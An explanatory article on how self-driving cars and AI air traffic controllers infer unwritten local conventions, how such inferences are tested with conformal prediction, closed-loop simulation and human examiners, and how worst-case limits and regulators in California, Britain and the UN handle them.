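Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an inferred constraint is correct, because the methods often share assumptions. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* applied three methods to the recorded HighD drivers, with no planted limit to check the results against. At 72 km/h, all three inferred a minimum distance of 60–80 metres between the centres of two cars. Near 144 km/h, one method gave 125–150 metres and the other two gave 160–180. At least one method must be wrong at the higher speed, and all three could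 still be wrong at 72 km/h despite agreeing.

The differences between the three estimates show what to look for next. If many drivers travelling at 144 km/h stay 155 metres behind the car in front, the two stricter estimates are too high. Drivers who stay 200 metres behind are consistent with all three estimates, so they don't help to choose between them.

### Scenes that separate two candidates

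Suppose an observer at a four-way stop has two candidate constraints for a driver coming from the south:

- **Stopping order:** he never enters before a car that stopped earlier.
- **Movement:** he never enters while another car is rolling forward.

The car that stops first usually also moves first, so both candidates predict that the southern driver will wait for it. A thousand ordinary recordings wouldn't tell them apart. Two less common scenes would:

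| Scene | Stopping order | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| The western car stopped first but stays still | He must wait | He may go |
| The southern driver stopped first, but the western car starts rolling | He may go | He must wait |

If the driver goes in the first scene, he doesn't follow the stopping order as a strict constraint, and if he goes in the second, he doesn't follow the movement constraint. Waiting is weaker evidence because a driver whose constraints allow him to go might still wait to check a map or, in the second scene, just to avoid a crash.

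Repeated waiting can still be informative. Suppose a driver who is free to go does so within five seconds 80% of the time. In the first scene, a driver who follows the movement constraint would then wait longer than five seconds only 20% of the time, while one who follows the stopping order would always do so. Each independent wait of this length favours the stopping order by a factor of five, and three favour it by a factor of 125.

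Developers can stage both scenes in a driving simulator or search for them in recordings. Staging them on a public road would mean deliberately confusing other drivers.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses conditions for a related problem, learning an expert's reward from demonstrations. The algorithm first tries every available set of conditions, then repeatedly requests a demonstration under those expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well under other conditions. The same approach could help choose scenes for testing constraints, although the experiments didn't examine this.

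### What a clean record proves

Suppose the observer settles on the stopping order and then sees 300 encounters without a violation. If drivers break the constraint with probability *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

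If 300 encounters produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1%. A fleet with 10,000 encounters of this kind a day could therefore meet up to 100 violations a day. Lowering that bound to one violation a day would take 30,000 encounters without a violation.

As with demonstrations, an encounter counts as evidence only if the driver had an opportunity and a reason to break the constraint. Encounters in traffic are also often not independent. If the 300 encounters involve 30 commuters who each either always or never obey the constraint, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 10% of commuters rather than 1% of encounters. Encounters may also be dependent because drivers copy the car ahead or share conditions such as a wet road.

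One remedy is to count larger units, which leaves fewer data points but avoids counting the same evidence several times. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) counts whole driving sessions instead of individual moments when the car makes a plan. For teams of robots, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) combines the errors of all robots of the same type into one score per mission, because robots that work together affect one another's errors.

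### Turning past errors into a margin

These two papers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a model has predicted the paths of pedestrians in 99 earlier encounters that it wasn't trained on. For each one, the developers record the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and, for a margin that should hold 90% of the time, take number

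$$k=\lceil (N+1)\times 0.9\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil=90$$

Here *N* is the number of encounters, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th error is 1.2 metres, the car allows for the pedestrian being up to 1.2 metres from the predicted path. In a new encounter, the pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of staying within that margin.

The guarantee holds even if the model has inferred the wrong constraint, because a model with larger errors gets a larger margin. A valid margin is therefore not evidence that the constraint is right. However, if two candidate constraints are calibrated on the same encounters and one requires a much smaller margin, that one predicts people's behavior better.

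The 90% is also an average over all encounters. If 5% of encounters involve a local custom that the model has missed, the margin could hold in only 14% of those and 94% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Developers should therefore check the encounters where the constraint matters separately from the rest.

Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. This assumption can fail when a car moves to another city. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that may differ between calibration and use.

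### When the margin changes what people do

The car can also break the assumption by changing how pedestrians behave. After calibration, it leaves them more room, and they walk differently in response. The old errors then describe how they behaved before the car changed its driving. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift. Their method collects new data with each new margin and recalibrates until the margin stops changing. In simulations with two or three agents, it improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

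*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds an allowance for how much people might react to the next change in the car's driving, to keep the margin valid in every round, not just at the end.

Suppose a car starts with a cautious margin of 2 metres, and the latest data suggest that 0.8 would be enough. Suppose also that every metre by which the car changes its margin could alter a pedestrian's path by up to 0.5 metres. The next margin *r* must then satisfy

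$$r\ \ge\ 0.8+0.5\,(2-r)$$

The smallest solution is 1.2 metres. The car uses that margin, collects new data and calculates again, so it becomes less cautious in steps.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car, a pedestrian who moved away from it, and a prediction model that deliberately ignored this reaction. They wanted the pedestrian to stay within the margin 90% of the time. With ordinary calibration, based on a pedestrian who didn't react to the car, this share fell to nearly zero. Their method met the target throughout, and its margin settled at about 0.78, compared with about 0.54 for ordinary calibration.

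A share near zero means the margin almost always failed to contain the pedestrian's path, not that the car almost always hit someone. This pedestrian was moving away from the car, so a wrong prediction could still end safely. In a separate test with simulated quadcopters, every method avoided collisions in all runs. The other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the margin changed.

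The method needs a safe starting margin and an upper bound on how strongly people react. In a simulation, researchers can calculate that bound from the equations for the pedestrian's movement. On a street, they would have to estimate it, and people may react more strongly as they learn what the car does.

### Asking drivers, pilots and floor staff

People who work or drive in a place can sometimes reject a false constraint immediately. Few drivers would accept the freeway formula's requirement to stay within 21 metres of the car alongside. Staff at the Orkla warehouse could probably have explained why they walked clockwise around the shelving, and a pilot could explain why he turns towards the runway at a particular point.

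Little published work covers reviewing inferred constraints in this way. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes close, using conformal prediction to turn people's feedback on a robot's behaviour into a region where errors are likely. But judging whether a robot behaved safely is a different task from judging whether a proposed rule exists.

A useful review would start with open questions, such as what newcomers to the junction get wrong, because a list of inferred rules can't reveal the ones the software missed. Each reviewer could then judge specific scenes alone before the group discusses them. Asking reviewers what they would do if they were very late helps distinguish a constraint from a preference, and asking where a rule stops applying helps establish its scope.

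People reviewing inferred rules may agree with any that sound plausible. To check for this, developers can mix the inferred rules with invented ones. If reviewers accept 80% of real rules and 60% of invented ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a rule is real by only 1.3. If they accept 10% of the invented ones instead, it multiplies the odds by 8.

People don't always know their own habits, and they may not admit to illegal ones. A driver might insist that he always waits his turn at a four-way stop, while recordings show him going whenever the other car hesitates. The recordings are better evidence of what he will do next. If reviewers disagree, there may be no shared convention at that junction, and a car shouldn't rely on one.

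## Testing the whole agent and limiting the harm of a wrong inference

A car that has inferred the right constraint can still crash, because people sometimes break it. On most roundabouts, drivers who are entering must give way to those already going round. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe relied too heavily on this rule in simulated traffic. When a car approached the roundabout with no sign of stopping, the software kept going and reacted only once the other car was in its path, which led to multiple crashes.

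If 99 drivers in 100 give way, a robotaxi that passes 50 entering cars a day will still meet a driver who doesn't about every two days. Better inference won't protect the robotaxi from that driver, because the constraint "drivers give way" already describes local driving well.

The same software also missed a constraint. While turning left on a green light, it stopped and blocked the traffic behind it because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction module had no information about traffic lights. The crash, however, happened at the roundabout, where the software had the rule right. The researchers had given it the true positions of the other vehicles, so they could rule out perception errors.

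### Why simulated traffic has to react

An open-loop test can mislead because the other road users can't react. Suppose a recording shows an oncoming driver who waited while a person turned left. If the software under test doesn't turn, the recorded driver still waits, so the test makes overly cautious driving look normal. If the software turns two seconds later than the person did, the recorded driver sets off at the recorded time and hits the car, so the test counts a reasonable turn as a crash.

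Closed-loop traffic solves this problem only if the simulated drivers react as people do. If they all brake for the car under test, software that has wrongly inferred that people always yield will pass. The simulation therefore needs drivers who fail to yield about as often as real ones do. It also needs data from a source independent of the recordings from which the car learned its constraints, because otherwise the same customs will probably be missing from both the simulation and the car's software.

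### Two tests at the University of Michigan

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes two tests that treat the driving software as a black box. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. Its 14 scenarios include a car cutting in, an unprotected left turn and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The researchers grade each case by how hard the tested car has to brake. A cut-in counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than drivers used in 99% of 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The researchers leave out trivial cases and those in which nobody could avoid a collision.

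The software faces every case three times. A single collision fails the scenario, and failing any scenario fails the whole test. The researchers chose the number of cases to give 95% confidence in a pass, but this assumes that software that handles one case will also handle similar ones. Autoware.Universe violated this assumption by getting stuck on a small roundabout only when an entering car was in a particular position relative to it. A limited set of cases could easily miss this fault.

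In the cut-in scenario, the other car changes lanes at a constant speed and doesn't react to the car being tested. This makes the test easy to repeat on a track. The test can show whether the software responds in time, but not how the software's own driving affects other people.

The Driving Intelligence Test uses traffic that reacts to the driving software being tested. The software drives laps through a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has junctions, roundabouts and a main road. The simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic, except that each has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjusted these errors until the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

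At that rate, the simulator would produce only about one crash every 340,000 miles. The researchers therefore make dangerous manoeuvres more common and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a manoeuvre happens in one of every 100,000 real encounters, and the simulator produces it in one of every 10. Each crash that results then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The correction works only if the estimate of one in 100,000 is right.

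Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. These results show the range:

| Scenario | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| A pedestrian uses a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| The tested car makes an unprotected left turn | 3% | Fail |
| Another car enters a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Another car turns left across its path | 56% | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |

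Where the software passed, it was often too cautious. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, and in 71% of the crosswalk runs it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. In about 3,500 simulated laps, it crashed an estimated once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It is research software, and Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

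They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the real track, where a dummy car turned left across its path and a dummy child stepped into the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in similar cases. The researchers present it only as a demonstration that the method works on real cars.

They adopt a definition of competence that includes "following reasonable road etiquette", but none of the 14 scenarios tests a local custom. A version for Pittsburgh would need simulated drivers who turn left first at some junctions and wait at others.

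### Waymo's model of a human driver

A crash rate measures how a car does on average. To judge how it handled a single close call, a tester needs to know what a good human driver would have done. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a computer model for this purpose called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

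*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that predicts several paths for another vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow the norms, such as staying in lane or yielding. The driver keeps to its current plan as long as the plan looks good. If the plan starts to look bad, for example because a collision is becoming likely, a quantity called surprise builds up. When surprise reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, which may be to brake, swerve or do both.

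In one simulation, the driver is travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so the total reaction time is 1.4 seconds.

The researchers then tested the model on a scenario they had not used to tune it. The driver has a green light, and a car on the cross street turns right on red without yielding. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. If the turning car didn't stop before turning, both the people and the model often crashed.

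When the researchers removed the model's expectation that others follow norms, it reacted earlier and avoided nearly all of these crashes. But in ordinary traffic this version was unrealistically cautious, because it prepared for everything that other cars could physically do. Trusting norms lets people drive at a normal pace but delays their reaction when someone breaks one. A self-driving car could therefore meet this benchmark and still crash because it expected another driver to follow a norm. Regulators may want to set a higher standard, since a self-driving car doesn't need the time a person takes to move a foot to the brake.

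*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), published by Waymo, compares the company's software with NIEON, an older model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. In simulations of 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal collisions, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo developed both the software and NIEON. The company has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so others can at least examine the newer model.

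ReD can't yet determine how a careful driver would handle a Pittsburgh left. Schumann and colleagues coded the norms by hand for each scenario, and the other vehicle in their simulations doesn't react. They acknowledge that at junctions without signals, whether one driver complies with a priority norm depends on what the other does. They also haven't evaluated the model's norms outside English-speaking countries.

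### Examining AI air traffic controllers

Human examiners can judge behaviour without a formula for what counts as good. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) reports how two AI controllers were examined under the framework that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, uses for its trainees. The trials took place in 2025 in the digital twin that Pepper and colleagues describe.

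Each AI controller handled three half-hour exercises from the final assessment, which the college hides from candidates. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then weighed the reports together. They judged four competencies, but not radio communication or human factors. The AI controller Hawk follows rules based partly on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy safety requirements.

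| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency, so neither passed. Hawk's developers used the first reports to revise it, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The assessor's comments on its planning were more favorable as a result.

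Safety remained the obstacle, although neither controller let aircraft get too close in the exercises the assessor commented on. The college requires controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no others followed. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Hawk would have scored perfectly on a metric that counted only aircraft closer than both 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

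### Whether examiners can detect unwritten practice

The examiners noticed a weakness that a simple metric would have missed, but ensuring separation is part of the college's course. The trial couldn't show whether the examiners would notice a breach of an unwritten local practice, because the college's invented sector has no such practices.

There is some reason to think they might. Falcon's routes looked less like the techniques controllers learn, and it scored lower than Hawk for controlling. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, report that controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural, and that these preferences are extremely hard to express as a cost function. An examiner can object to an untidy heading without being able to define one. But an unusual route may be safe, so an examiner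 who marks it down may be penalising only unfamiliarity.

Examiners also disagree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by AI controllers. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Their agreement was far better than chance and about as strong for machines as for people, but one examiner's opinion would be weak evidence about a subtle habit.

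Researchers could test this directly by planting violations, much as they plant constraints to test inference methods. They could take recordings from a real sector, alter some so that the controller departs from one known local habit but does everything else the same, and count how many working controllers notice.

### Limits that don't depend on custom

Ensuring separation protects aircraft even when a controller's expectations are wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's model of cautious driving, applies a similar idea to cars. Its safe following distance assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment. The car behind might accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brake only moderately. The distance it needs is

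$$d=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b_min* or more, and the front car brakes at *b_max* or less.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and *a* is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8. During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

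The formula doesn't depend on why the driver in front brakes or what customs he follows. If a car has inferred that local drivers accept gaps of 15 metres, it can still keep a gap of 40. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car to give up its right of way when another driver clearly won't yield, a rule that might have prevented some of the roundabout crashes in the Michigan tests.

Under a limit of this kind, a self-driving car can offer a Pittsburgh left but not accept one. Suppose it wants to turn left in front of an oncoming car that is stopped 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. If the oncoming driver pulls away at 3 m/s², he will reach that point in 3.2 seconds. The self-driving car has to travel 14 metres to get clear, which takes 3.7 seconds at 2 m/s², so it can't treat the turn as safe without assuming that the other driver will wait or brake. When the self-driving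 car is going straight, it can always pause to let someone else turn.

IEEE 2846, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such models need about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do. One is how hard a car in front might brake. Others might be how fast a pedestrian about to cross could move, or how fast a vehicle hidden behind a parked lorry could emerge. The standard doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two companies can both follow it and keep very different distances.

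In air traffic control, the equivalent is to plan for pilots not responding. Agent Mallard, the AI controller that Kent and colleagues are developing, checks each plan by simulating the next hour of traffic. It repeats the simulation with different winds, late responses from pilots, and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, during which aircraft continue on their last instructions. It accepts the plan only if the aircraft stay apart every time. So far, the researchers have tested it only in simplified scenarios.

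### The objection to worst-case limits

Critics object that such limits are either too cautious or only as reliable as their assumptions. For example, the required following distance falls from 40 metres to 13 if the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², but rises to 65 if the front car might hit a stationary lorry and stop almost instantly. A company that plans for the lorry will have a slow car that other drivers constantly cut in front of, while one that assumes its car can brake at 8 m/s² will have a limit that fails on ice.

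Defenders reply that the physical assumptions are at least explicit and open to inspection. An engineer can measure how hard cars brake on a wet road, but nobody can look up how often drivers at a particular junction follow a local custom. Physical assumptions also hold up better when a car moves to a new city, although ice and worn brakes can still make them wrong.

The reply is convincing for following distances but less so for junctions. In dense traffic, a car that assumes nothing about other people's behaviour may never get to move, so a usable limit has to include some assumption that they will react. Even then, the car can use an inferred custom without making anyone's safety depend on it. If it predicts that an oncoming driver will wait, it can creep forward to show its intention while still able to stop before their paths cross. It completes the turn only once it could get clear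 even if the driver set off and braked late, so the result of a wrong prediction is a few seconds' delay.

### Noticing when people stop fitting the model

When a car keeps mispredicting another vehicle, as the Waymos did with the towed pickup they hit, it can leave that vehicle more room. The simulated driver in Waymo's research makes a similar check on one vehicle at a time. When another car starts to leave its lane, the simulated driver stops assuming it will follow the norms and considers more dangerous paths it might take.

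Checking a local custom requires observing several drivers. Suppose a car's model predicts that 90% of oncoming drivers at a junction will wait for someone turning left, and the car stops relying on the model when two drivers in a row don't wait. If the model is right, this causes a false alarm about once every 110 drivers. If only half the drivers wait, the alarm comes after six drivers on average, three of whom won't have waited. The car therefore needs a limit that protects it from drivers who don't wait before the alarm is raised.

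This check would not have helped Autoware.Universe on the roundabout, where the driver who failed to yield was an exception. The car would instead have to track whether that driver could still stop comfortably. A driver approaching at 10 m/s who is 20 metres from the line can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². At 8 metres he would need 6.25 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. If he hasn't started to brake by then, the car should assume he won't yield, even if the rules require him to.

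Slowing down early is usually the best response because it gives the car more time and has few drawbacks. Braking hard can cause a collision from behind, which is why the Michigan researchers count overreaction as a fault. Asking a person for help works only if the car has time to wait. A remote assistant can interpret a police officer's gesture for a car stopped at a junction. But a car on a freeway at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in five seconds, so it has to slow down on its own before anyone can help.

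### What regulators require

California has some of the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new ones on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others to be phased in. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one, and for light vehicles each phase must cover 50,000 miles. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

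The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. If a car drove all 100,000 miles without a crash, its true rate could still be one crash every 33,000 miles, ten times the rate in Michigan's records for human drivers. The safety case therefore matters more. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance. Before allowing commercial use, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

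Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. With such a message, the car doesn't have to infer the constraint, though two minutes could be too long for a rolling roadblock. The DMV may also act against an "imminent hazard", the reason it gave for barring Waymo from freeways in November, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

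Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes British law on careless driving, where courts ask whether someone drove as a competent and careful driver would. A court can consider local circumstances after the event, but a developer has to decide in advance what such a driver would do. The ten safety principles in the government's 2026 consultation, described earlier, were still drafts.

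UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it. It requires the system to follow local traffic rules and not to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. For cut-ins, its guidance includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Unlike Waymo's model, this one uses the same reaction time however surprising the situation is. A working party approved a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and the final vote was due that June.

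| | California | Britain | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions |
| Main evidence | Test mileage and a safety case | Assessment against safety principles, still in draft in 2026 | Tests and an audit of the company's safety work |
| Closest it comes to informal norms | Reports of hard braking and stuck vehicles | Draft principle that other road users should understand the car's behaviour | Model of a competent and careful driver |

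None of these provisions specifically requires a company to show which customs its cars have inferred, or what happens when an inference is wrong. The British draft comes closest, because a car that ignores a local custom may be hard for people there to understand. California's reports of hard braking and stuck vehicles could reveal a misread custom, but only after the mistake has caused trouble on the road.

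A company could include better evidence in a safety case without any change in the law. It could reverse a custom that its software has inferred, so that the software expects oncoming drivers to wait at junctions where the simulated drivers never do. It could then repeat its closed-loop tests and report how many more collisions occur.
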